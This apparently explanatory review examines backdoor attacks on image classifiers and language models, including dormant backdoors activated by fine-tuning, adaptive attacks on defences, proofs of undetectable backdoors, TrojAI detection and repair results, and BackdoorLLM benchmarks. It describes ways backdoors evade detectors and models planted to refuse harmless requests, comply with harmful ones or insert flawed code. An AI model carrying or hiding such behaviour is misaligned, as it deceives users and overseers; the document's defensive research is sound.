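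The experiments used CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, as an image classifier. The table shows the results when the attacker prepared the model using ImageNet and the user fine-tuned it on Caltech101, a dataset of photographs in about a hundred categories.

| Attack | ASR before the user's fine-tuning | ASR after it |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 91.2% | 4.5% |
| Blended | 99.96% | 28.7% |
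| BadCLIP | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| Dormant Backdoor | 0.1% | 99.2% |

Across five datasets, the dormant attack's ASR was always below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% after. It stayed at 94% or more when Li and colleagues changed the fine-tuning method, the optimiser or the learning rate. The model also passed seven defences that flagged both *BadNets* and Blended, including Neural Cleanse and STRIP. Li and colleagues attribute this to the defences' assumption that a backdoor is already active during a scan. If that is right, scanning the downloaded model is too early, and users should at least repeat the scan after fine-tuning.

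Some of the 99% success rate might come from an ordinary adversarial example rather than a backdoor. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, which the attacker optimises together with the model. Such patterns can sometimes fool a clean network too, and the main comparison includes no success rate for the trigger on a clean model after fine-tuning.

A similar attack works on language models, at least small ones. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes models that look harmless in safety evaluations but start to insert advertisements, comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones once a user fine-tunes them on most ordinary datasets. The attacker doesn't control the user's data or the training settings. Fine-tuning replaces the trigger, so the behaviour can then appear without any special input.

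### What a classifier could have predicted

Small image experiments correctly suggested that backdoors can survive later training. Pang and colleagues had already found that retraining a whole network cut the ASR of one attack by more than half and barely affected another. Attacks that use fine-tuning to activate a backdoor also began with image networks. These results were good reason not to rely on clean fine-tuning to make a language model safe, but they offered no good way to predict which backdoors would survive, since the order of the attacks reversed even between two image tasks.

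The evidence is more mixed on the expectation that larger networks are easier to backdoor. Hu and colleagues' results support it, but the coding agents show no steady trend with size, and the replication of *Sleeper Agents* weakly suggests the opposite. One reason may be that learning a backdoor is different from keeping it through later training, and a benchmark with a single training run can't separate the two.

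Some of the most important results have no counterpart in a standard classifier benchmark. One is that later clean training can teach a model the format it needs to act on earlier poison. Classifiers couldn't have revealed this, because they can give their answers as soon as their one training run ends. They also learn from labelled pictures, so they can't pick up a false rule from a paragraph of prose. And because a classifier normally gives the same answer to the same picture every time, researchers had no reason to ask whether an attack that works on one attempt in fifty should count as a failure, or as nearly certain to succeed eventually against an agent that handles thousands of requests.

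## How much does a defence's benchmark score say about an attacker who knows the defence?

A good benchmark score is very weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows about it. A benchmark runs a fixed set of attacks, but this attacker can look for the attack that the defence handles worst.

### Average protection and worst-case protection

Suppose a benchmark runs ten attacks against a defence, which reduces the attack success rate (ASR) of nine to 0% but leaves the tenth at 100%. The average ASR is only 10%, but that is the chance of success for an attacker who picks one of the ten methods at random. An attacker who has read the results will use the tenth method and succeed every time.

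Reporting the worst result instead of the average helps only partly, because the list is incomplete. For any defence:

Average ASR of the tested attacks ≤ highest ASR of the tested attacks ≤ highest ASR of all attacks available to the attacker

A defender needs an upper limit on how often an attacker who knows the defence can succeed. A benchmark gives only a lower limit, because it tests only some of the possible attacks. Adding attacks may bring that limit closer to the attacker's highest possible success rate, but nobody can tell from the scores how large the remaining gap is.

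The gap between a defence's benchmark score and its performance against a real attacker is probably smallest when the attacker posts poisoned web pages without knowing the defence, and largest when the attacker supplies finished weights. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the defence and has plenty of computing power, so that a defence can't do well in a test just because the attacker was weak.

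*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied that standard to 12 defences for language models. The defences were meant to stop jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero. Neither kind of attack needs a backdoor, so the figures don't carry over to backdoor defences. But backdoor defences could easily have a similar gap between reported and actual robustness, since developers had considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58% of the defences that Abad and colleagues surveyed.

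### Backdoor detectors outside their usual range

Even mild adaptation can defeat a backdoor detector. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) began with three detectors that do well on a standard test set of 140 text classifiers, half of them backdoored, from the ninth round of TrojAI. PICCOLO and DBS search for a piece of text that flips a model's answers. The third, Meta Classifier, learns from examples to tell clean and backdoored models apart by simple statistics of their weights.

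| Detector | Clean models it passed | Backdoored models it caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta Classifier | 100% | 69% |

The researchers then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. They used two datasets, one of film reviews and one of hate speech, and three triggers: a rare word, a sentence and a grammatical structure. They trained the backdoor into some models with settings from the usual range and into others with settings outside it.

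Across two datasets, three triggers and three detectors, the unusual settings made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Meta Classifier's detection rate for backdoored hate-speech models fell from 100% to zero. The attacker lost little by evading detection, since the harder-to-detect backdoors still had an average ASR of at least 74%, and the models' clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points of that of models trained with the usual settings.

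In some of the other comparisons, the defence's score was already so low that it had little room to fall. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models in TrojAI's set, but switching to a collection of film-review models was enough to reduce that to almost none, even with ordinary settings and no attempt to evade detection.

Meta Classifier's collapse is easier to explain. Yan and colleagues trained it on 100 models with settings drawn from the same ranges TrojAI had used for its test set, so the benchmark tested the detector on the kind of model it had learned from. Some of the models trained outside those ranges had quite different weight statistics. The researchers suggest training detectors on a wider range of backdoored models. That might fix this weakness, but an attacker could then look for another.

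The experiment covers one network, two datasets and backdoors that only produce wrong labels. The researchers say they didn't test larger models such as Llama or other planted behaviours, and have no general fix. They also never designed a backdoor against one specific detector, so a determined attacker might do better. But no single change of settings worked best against all three detectors, so a defender who ran several detectors might catch more backdoors. That defender would also get more false alarms, since DBS alone wrongly flagged 17% of TrojAI's clean models.

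### The same gap in adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples have more experience with this problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined an image classifier built to resist adversarial examples. The classifier takes noisy copies of each picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of the network's layers. Its inventors had tested it with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. The table shows the share of 100 test pictures that the classifier labelled correctly.

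| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Best adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The reported success rates on CIFAR-100 are 52% for AutoAttack, the standard suite, and over 85% for the adaptive attack. Both figures include the 36% of images that the classifier got wrong without any attack. Excluding those, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points and the adaptive attack by about 50, so AutoAttack revealed only about a third of the weakness.

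AutoAttack relies mainly on the gradient, which describes how the network's error changes as each pixel changes. The defence's random noise and its rule for combining predictions made the gradient unreliable, so AutoAttack often missed misleading pictures that existed. Zhang and colleagues got round this using only known techniques. They conclude that the main problem with evaluations of such defences is their method, since breaking a defence no longer takes new research ideas.

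The parallel with backdoors isn't exact, because an attacker can keep adjusting a misleading image while the classifier is in use but has to plant a backdoor in advance.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Under standard assumptions from cryptography, no detector can catch every backdoor, however well it does on benchmarks. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, and illustrated it with a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. A dishonest company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company find a very slight change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, that makes the classifier approve it. The company can sell this service to applicants.

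A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Every practical detector would have a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 against such a backdoor. The proof has two versions, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

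| | Queries only | Full inspection |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | The classifier's answers to inputs it chooses | All the weights and the training data |
| Which classifiers | Any | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights |
| What the company tampers with | The finished classifier | Only the random numbers used in training |
| What the proof assumes | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |

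The queries-only version uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a routine that checks whether one part of an application is a valid signature of the rest and, if so, changes the decision. The bank would have to forge a signature to find such an application by testing. That is infeasible if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. But someone who studied the weights might notice the checking routine.

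In the full-inspection version, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but hides a pattern in its "random" numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues show that anyone with an efficient way to spot the pattern could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable. For one type of network, the problem concerns short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For another, the problem is detecting a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

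Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, but the lattice assumption has held up under recent scrutiny. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reviews results that Anthropic shared with them. Anthropic reported a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure, but no improved attack on systems that use unstructured lattices, the general kind that the backdoor proof relies on.

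### What the proof leaves open

The proof rules out a universal detector, but it is far from a practical attack on a foundation model. The full-inspection version covers only networks with a single hidden layer, and its inventors call it a proof of concept. They leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training, which every foundation model goes through. The attacker must also be the company that trains the network. The same researchers think a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, so the proof is of little use to an attacker who poisons training data by posting web pages.

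The full-inspection backdoor also has practical weaknesses. Its key is a fixed pattern that the company adds to every input, so anyone who compares one altered application with the original can recover the key and reuse it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) identifies a more basic flaw in the lattice version. People without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those made with it, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

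Later work has removed some of these limits. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends a proof of this kind to pretrained image classifiers, including vision transformers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but only if an honest developer would also have obfuscated the finished model, which means cryptographically scrambling its workings. Bogdanov and colleagues describe that construction as far from practical.

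An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that avoids querying the model on the attacker's input. If the correct answers follow a linear function f, for example, then f(x) = f(x + u) − f(u) for any u. To get the answer for an input x, a defender can choose u at random, query the model at x + u and at u, and subtract the second result from the first. The method needs a task whose correct answers follow a fairly simple mathematical rule, so it doesn't work for writing an email or a program.

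### What fixed benchmarks are good for

An adaptive test measures the tester's skill and effort as well as the defence, which makes comparisons difficult. Nasr and colleagues warn that their results aren't necessarily comparable across the 12 defences, because they kept each defence's original test conditions. With a fixed set of attacks, two laboratories can test and rank defences under the same conditions.

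Adaptive attacks can also have bugs. In the first version of the attack on the multi-resolution image classifier, an error let Zhang and colleagues change pixels by up to ten times the permitted amount. One of the defence's inventors found the error. A standard suite that many people have used is less likely to contain such a mistake. Routine checks can also be useful, and one would have exposed the weakness of the inventors' original evaluation. This check alters the network so that every picture has a misclassified near neighbour, then counts how often the attack finds one. The attack used in that evaluation found one only 60% of the time.

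Fixed tests can also expose a weak defence without the expense of hiring experts to design an attack against it. When Abad and colleagues ran the old and simple *BadNets* attack against a defence called incompatibility clustering, the attack success rate was still 93.8%. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) likewise treats non-adaptive attacks as a valuable baseline, though one that misses what a well-resourced attacker could do.

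Cost limits adaptive testing even in research. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports results for fixed attacks on 420 test cases but for adaptive attacks on only 40, because running the adaptive attacks on every case would have been too expensive. Defences with a low attack success rate under the fixed attacks had rates of up to 50% under the adaptive ones. Some of that gap may arise because the 40 cases were chosen from those already known to be vulnerable.

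A defence that scores well also offers some protection. Many attackers may download published code and run it with the default settings, which is close to what a benchmark simulates. If the defence stops them, the remaining attackers have to spend time and skill on something new.

Some defences have also withstood attackers who knew about them. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for systems in which a small model drafts text and a large one accepts or rejects it. An active backdoor changes how often the large model accepts the draft. When the researchers trained backdoors to hide this change, the backdoors either remained easy to detect, with a ROC-AUC of 0.92 in one case, or lost much of their effect. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) reports that, in one test, a detector for models that connect images and text still caught 97.5% of backdoored models even though the attacker had tried to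 suppress the feature it looks for. These results are much better evidence than a score against fixed attacks, but in both cases the detector's inventors designed the attack, and outsiders might find a better one.

### Why a failure is more informative than a pass

Suppose that one in ten new defences would withstand an attacker who knows the defence. If all of these robust defences pass a fixed benchmark, and 60% of the fragile ones do too, a pass raises the chance that a defence is robust from 10% to only about 16% (0.10 / (0.10 + 0.54)), while a failure lowers it to zero. These numbers are invented, but a pass is weak evidence of robustness whenever fragile defences often pass. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had done well in their original tests.

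A defence that fails on a small benchmark may still work elsewhere. Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100 but well on ImageNet-1K, and unsuitable settings can make an otherwise effective defence fail. But one failure refutes the claim that a defence works in general, and anyone who still wants to use it on a foundation model should have to show why the weakness wouldn't matter there. Passing shows only that the defence stops the tested attacks at the settings used, and an attacker who knows the defence has no reason to choose one of those.

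## What happened when the TrojAI programme moved from small image models to language models?

TrojAI's research teams kept scoring well as the models grew, but they had to rebuild their detectors for each new kind of model. Their perfect scores on language models were against backdoors that were unusually easy to find. The US intelligence research agency IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to more kinds of model and to removing backdoors. Because the testing method stayed much the same while the models changed from small image classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters, the programme is close to a direct test of whether findings from small models transfer.

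### Hidden models and sealed detectors

TrojAI assumed that an organisation receives a finished model from someone else and must decide whether to trust it. For each round, testers at NIST and partner institutions trained a set of models, about half of them with backdoors. They published some of the models for participating teams to learn from and kept the rest hidden.

Each team submitted its detector as a container, a single file holding the program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on the hidden models in a virtual machine with no internet connection, so nobody could inspect the models or help the detector. The detector estimated the probability that each model had a backdoor.

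NIST first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, which is −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gives the correct answer. The penalty is 0.69 for a guess of 0.5, but 4.6 for a confident mistake with p = 0.01. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid such large penalties, so the programme switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

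According to Reese and colleagues, the rounds used 19,264 models, and the testers trained another 28,235 that they left out. The table shows the best ROC-AUC for each of the programme's two detection methods in some of the main rounds. A dash means that Reese and colleagues' tables for that method have no score for the round.

| Round | Task | Published models | Hidden test models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
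|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 1,000 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 1,007 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 1,656 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| September 2021 | Answering questions from a text | 120 | 360 | 0.92 | – |
| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 288 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
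| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| August 2023 | Answering questions from a text | 120 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| February 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| April 2024 | Language model | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | – |
| October 2024 | Instruction-following language model | 11 | 136 | – | – |

Other rounds covered malware detectors and agents that learn by trial and error to cross a simple grid.

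The first language-model round had only 12 hidden models, too few for a perfect score to show that a detector rarely misses backdoors. If six of them had backdoors, a detector that guessed would rank all six above the clean ones about once in 924 tries, so the perfect scores were unlikely to be luck. But a detector that misses 40% of such backdoors would still catch all six about 5% of the time (0.6⁶).

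### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights without running the model on any input. In its basic form it has four steps:

1. The team takes the published models, which it knows to be clean or backdoored.
2. It reduces the weights in each layer to a few statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread. It may add the largest singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions.
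3. It trains a small classifier to tell clean from backdoored models by these statistics.
4. It calculates the same statistics for a new model and gets a probability from the classifier.

The method is fast. One team evaluated all the models in a round on PDF malware detectors in about ten minutes, with a ROC-AUC of 0.99.

Another version uses individual weights. It picks up to 1,000 of the most informative ones, collected in a list θ, and fits a logistic regression:

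Probability of a backdoor = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b))

Here w holds the importance of each selected weight and b is a constant. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so the same position can mean different things in two networks. Sorting the weights by value fixes this but discards their positions. For vision transformers trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90. For vision transformers in TrojAI's September 2022 round, whose makers typically started from a pretrained network, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. Positions already matched from one of these networks to another, so sorting removed useful information.

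Weight analysis is much easier when the defender can subtract the original model's weights and examine only what changed in fine-tuning. This was possible in principle for all of TrojAI's language models, because they were fine-tuned from public models. The subtraction wouldn't help against a backdoor that entered during pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, because no clean original would exist.

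One of the research teams compared models of different sizes, keeping the dataset and trigger type fixed, and found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew. A large network can spread a backdoor over many small changes, which are harder to spot than the larger changes a small network needs. Larger models also have more weights to examine, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this trend because the networks also differed in design.

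They also argue that spare capacity matters, not just size. A backdoor can hide in the many weights that a big network hardly needs for a simple task, but a network working at its limit has less room for one. By that argument, a large language model trained on a very broad task might have less room than its size suggests. The weight-analysis scores end just before the language-model rounds, so they don't show how far the size trend extends.

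### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion, the defender tries to reconstruct the trigger. For an image classifier, the defender adds a patch of random colours to clean pictures from one category. They then calculate how each pixel in the patch affects the network's answer, and change the pixels step by step until the network assigns the pictures to a different category. They repeat this for other pairs of categories and, as with Neural Cleanse, look for a pair that needs an unusually small patch.

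Trying every pair takes a long time. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University's team, works on one candidate category at a time and uses more computation on those whose patches are shrinking quickly. It cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier methods.

Text is harder than images because a word can't change gradually into another word. PICCOLO, from the same team, replaces the unknown trigger word with a probability for every word in the vocabulary. The defender can adjust these probabilities gradually, and the words that end up with high ones become candidate triggers. PICCOLO then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It had a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models.

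PICCOLO still relies on the model having a few possible answers. A language model can write anything, so the defender knows neither the trigger nor the output it is supposed to cause. BAIT, Purdue's method for language models, searches for the output instead:

1. The defender collects a set of ordinary prompts without a trigger.
2. After every prompt, the defender places the same token as the start of the model's answer.
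3. The defender averages the model's probabilities for the next token over all the prompts, adds a likely token to the answer, and repeats.
4. If the same continuation stays highly probable whatever the prompt, the defender flags the model.

This works because a model trained to give a fixed response after a trigger also learns that each token of the response follows the previous one. Once the defender supplies the first token, the model tends to complete the rest even without the trigger.

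Searching for the output rather than the trigger also leaves far fewer candidates. Llama 2, the basis of the models in the April 2024 round, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 possible first tokens of an answer but about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

Purdue's team tested BAIT on 125 language models, most of which it had fine-tuned itself. BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search methods that look for a trigger and an output together. One of the five, DBS, had done well on TrojAI's earlier text classifiers. This is the programme's clearest evidence that the general idea of reconstructing hidden behaviour carried over to language models, while an existing tool that used it did not.

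### Backdoors that were easy to find

The backdoors in the April 2024 round suited BAIT because each one linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made the backdoors very easy to detect. In one of their examples, the trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the model supplied the last two words whenever it saw the first. Another team also reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in this round by looking for word sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly.

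The testers then made the backdoors less rigid. They trained models to answer the user's question correctly and then advertise a fictional product related to it. The models wrote advertisements that weren't in the training data, so a method like BAIT had no fixed response to recover. The trigger-inversion scores don't cover the October 2024 round, and the perfect scores from April don't show how trigger inversion would perform on it.

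The April round was also easy because the testers admitted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers had an ASR above 95%. An attacker may not need a rate that high, and none of the agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored had a single-attempt ASR near 95%.

### The test on weaker backdoors

Part of the testing team therefore took models that NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* had trained but left out of the official sets, and for two rounds ran existing detectors on those with weaker backdoors.

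The first was the question-answering round of August 2023. Its measure of success was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer matches the expected one. The official backdoored models scored above 0.75 on clean questions and also on triggered ones, where the expected answer was the one the attacker had chosen. The weaker models also scored above 0.75 on clean questions, but most scored only 0.1 to 0.4 on triggered ones, and none scored above 0.6. The researchers ran every detector the teams had submitted up to March 2024. The median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, and detectors with high official scores didn't consistently lose more than the others.

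For the April 2024 language-model round, the researchers found 12 models that still did well on general knowledge questions but had an attack success rate below 95% for every trigger. They tested only each team's best detector, because the detectors took longer to run. Four of these detectors had a ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the official models, but their results on the 12 models with weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

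| | Question answering | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Official backdoored models | F1 above 0.75 on triggered questions | ASR above 95% for every trigger |
| Weaker backdoors | F1 mostly 0.1 to 0.4 | ASR below 95% for every trigger |
| Detectors tested | All submissions up to March 2024 | The best from each team |
| Result | Median ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 | Of four detectors with perfect scores, the worst fell to about guessing |

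At least one detector with a perfect score on question answering performed very poorly on weaker backdoors in language models. A team that had seen only the question-answering result could reasonably have expected the detector to work on those too.

The comparison is limited because twelve models are too few to give a precise score. The researchers also picked these four detectors because they had done best on another small set, so some decline was likely. The cause of the decline is also unclear. A weaker backdoor may give the attacker's response a lower probability, which would hide it from detectors that look for responses with unusually high probability.

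### Reading a backdoor inside the model

The testers also looked for backdoors in the activity inside language models, using linear probes, which are about the simplest way to read information from a network. For each backdoor, they recorded the model's internal activity at the last token of inputs that activated the backdoor and of inputs that didn't, then subtracted the second group's average from the first's. The further a new input's activity lies along the resulting direction, the more likely it is that the input has activated the backdoor.

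The researchers trained a probe at every layer for each backdoor in 40 models from the April 2024 round, including models that had missed the official standard. The best layer's ROC-AUC averaged 0.935. To check that the probes weren't just recognising a word, they added the last word of the trigger to the clean inputs, and the best probes did equally well. Most of the improvement across layers came within the first four of the model's 32.

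The results depended heavily on how the testers planted the backdoor. When the response always came immediately after the trigger in the training text, the average ROC-AUC was 0.998. When it could come anywhere after the trigger, the average was 0.865. Within this second group, ASR had a weak, slightly negative relationship with how easy the backdoor was to detect, although a high ASR had at first seemed to make detection easier. Two equally effective backdoors can therefore differ a lot in how easy they are to detect, and an attacker who controls the training text can choose the harder kind.

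These ROC-AUCs measure how well a probe detects whether a particular input has activated a backdoor, which is different from what the detectors' scores measure. The researchers needed the trigger to train the probe, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build the same one.

The testers also tried sparse autoencoders, a method that doesn't need the trigger. It breaks a network's activity into a large number of features, many of which a person can interpret. In a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully", the testers looked for a feature that belonged to the backdoor. The trigger changed which features were active, but so did "talkative", an ordinary word used for comparison, so they couldn't conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

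### How far a detector carried over

To see how specialised the detectors were, the testers ran those submitted to three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on models from the other two rounds. Many did poorly outside their own round, even though the task was the same and the rounds were at most six months apart. One leading team's February 2021 detectors did well on that round but poorly on both earlier ones. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and some of its February 2021 submissions also did well on the August models and fairly well on the December ones.

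Many detectors also did better on the published models than on the hidden ones, which suggests that they had partly memorised their training examples. The testers found no evidence that teams had learned the hidden test set through repeated submissions, since scores on a further set of unseen models were about as good as those on the hidden set.

Two detectors did continue to perform well on a new version of the same kind of task. A detector for agents that cross a grid had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in the environment it was built for and 0.98 in a new one, without adjustment. BAIT kept its perfect score when the testers revised the language-model round.

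A separate analysis found that many detectors were robust to changes in network design and source dataset but extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the model's accuracy and the type of trigger. This is a problem for defenders because an attacker who trains the model chooses most of these. The result is also consistent with Yan and colleagues' finding that unusual training settings can hide a backdoor.

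The teams had to do substantial new work to move between images and text, even when the basic idea stayed the same. A high TrojAI score in one area is therefore better evidence that experts could build a detector for another area than that the existing detector would work there. NIST similarly warns on its leaderboard that the results apply to the dataset tested and don't show how good a detector is in general.

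### Weaknesses in clean models

Clean models often have weaknesses that look like backdoors. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. These weaknesses, which the testers call "natural trojans", caused many of the programme's false alarms.

It is hard to tell a backdoored model from a clean one by how often a reconstructed trigger works. Purdue's team could find patches that fooled clean object detectors more than half the time, and many of its reconstructions of real triggers worked only 50% to 70% of the time.

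The team's Ex-Ray method compares the suspected trigger with the normal differences between two categories. It first finds the internal features that separate, say, cats from dogs in clean pictures. If a patch that makes the model label cats as dogs relies mostly on the same features, Ex-Ray treats the patch as natural and doesn't report a backdoor. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

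This reduces false alarms but could also lead a defender to ignore a real weakness. Whether a weakness was planted or arose naturally matters more for working out who is responsible than for deciding whether a model is safe to use.

Ex-Ray needs two categories to compare, and a language model that writes free text doesn't have them. Reese and colleagues found little research on natural trojans in language models. They studied planted backdoors and found that attention to a trigger word was higher in the backdoored models than in a clean model, but they used only five prompts for each of two triggers. Nobody yet knows how often a language-model detector would raise a false alarm because of a natural weakness.

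### Removing the backdoor

In 2024 TrojAI added rounds in which teams had to repair models. It scored them by fidelity:

Fidelity = [(ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before] × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

For a clean model, the first part counts as 1, so only lost accuracy lowers the score. For language models, the testers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four answer choices per question.

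The best method described for image classifiers reduced ASR to 7% and kept at least 96% accuracy on clean images. Its fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97, depending on which of two reported figures is right. On language models, the best fidelity on the leaderboard at the end of 2024 was 0.52, and the repaired models still had an average ASR of 66%. The sample program that NIST supplied as a template scored 0.45. Judging from the leaderboard's averages, nine of the 21 models were clean, so a method that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43 (9/21). The submission with the lowest remaining ASR, 41%, reduced MMLU scores to 25%, the same as random guessing.

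Repair therefore carried over much less well than detection. Differences in training material may explain part of the gap. The image method learned from 288 similar networks, while teams in the language round had only two published models.

### Are traditional detection methods obsolete?

The final report's executive summary claims that language models "make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible". It attributes this to the huge number of possible inputs and to subtle new triggers, such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation.

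In the TrojAI programme's own results, older tools that search for a trigger did poorly on language models, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.61 in Purdue's tests, partly because there are so many possible triggers. BAIT avoids most of that search and found fixed-response backdoors in models with about 7 billion parameters, so detection is possible and does not always require too much computation. A company worried that someone has trained a downloaded model to output a particular malicious command has good reason to run a scan like BAIT.

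The claim is more convincing for backdoors without a fixed response. A backdoor might activate on any question about computer science, or make the model put a different flaw into each program it writes, as it did in the *Sleeper Agents* models. A method that looks for one repeated output would miss these. TrojAI's results don't include a detector that finds them reliably, though that doesn't prove nobody could build one.

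Reese and colleagues report that the programme covered models above about 7 billion parameters, advanced reasoning models and agents only partly or not at all. For these systems TrojAI offers methods worth adapting, but no measured detection rate that an assessor could use.

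## Do benchmarks built for language models and agents close the gap?

Newer benchmarks close part of the gap by covering free text, combined text and images, and agents' actions. But most still use fixed triggers and attacks that are not adapted to the defence, and none of the five main suites poisons a foundation model's pretraining data.

Backdoor research moved quickly beyond image labels. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (2024) appeared in February, before language models had a broad backdoor benchmark of their own. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) released one, *BackdoorLLM*, that August. Benchmarks for low-compute fine-tuning and for audio followed in 2025, then ones for vision-language models and robots in November 2025 and for agents in January 2026.

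### Four ways to attack a language model

BackdoorLLM contains more than 200 experiments with eight attacks, on models from about 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The attacks work in four ways:

- Data poisoning. The attacker fine-tunes the model on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. Five of the eight attacks do this.
- Weight poisoning. The attacker edits some of the model's parameters directly, using about 15 examples.
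- Hidden-state manipulation. The attacker adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, which pushes its answers in a chosen direction.
- Hijacked reasoning. The attacker puts worked examples in the prompt, in which a trigger leads to an extra, false step of reasoning.

Only the first two change the model's weights. The others require the attacker to control the running software or the prompt, so they help little in assessing a model poisoned during training.

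The table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) of the five data poisoning attacks when the trigger is present. The refusal row is calculated from the individual results, because two of the published averages don't match them.

| Attacker's goal | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 13 billion | Llama-3, 8 billion | Mistral, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabel the sentiment of a text | 96% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
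| Slant what the model writes | 33% | 57% | 49% | 53% |
| Refuse a harmless request | 84% | 90% | 82% | 85% |
| Comply with a harmful request | 84% | 90% | 84% | 89% |

Some of these figures overstate the backdoor's effect. The sentiment task has only two labels, so the original models already gave the attacker's label 51% to 57% of the time. The original Mistral model complied with 83% of the harmful requests, so the backdoor added about six percentage points. The effect is much clearer in the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, where compliance rose from 16% to 90%.

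All five attacks draw on the same three fixed strings: an invented word, a phrase about OpenAI and a phrase giving the year as 2024. They differ mainly in which strings they insert and where. The year phrase on its own slanted the models' writing only 5% to 13% of the time, but it made the same models comply with harmful requests at least 79% of the time. A trigger's rank therefore depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

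The amount of poison is also unrealistic. For harmful requests, Li and colleagues used 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones, so half of the fine-tuning set was poisoned, compared with at most 10% in BackdoorBench. Cutting the poisoned examples to 100 lowered the attack success rate by only five to nine percentage points, so the experiments don't show how few an attack would need.

### Three different trends with size

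Reese and colleagues cite BackdoorLLM as a sign that larger models may be more vulnerable to certain backdoors. The results differ by type of attack.

The success of data poisoning attacks shows no clear trend with model size. Three of the attacks made a 70-billion-parameter Llama model comply with harmful requests 84% of the time on average, the same rate as for the 7-billion-parameter model.

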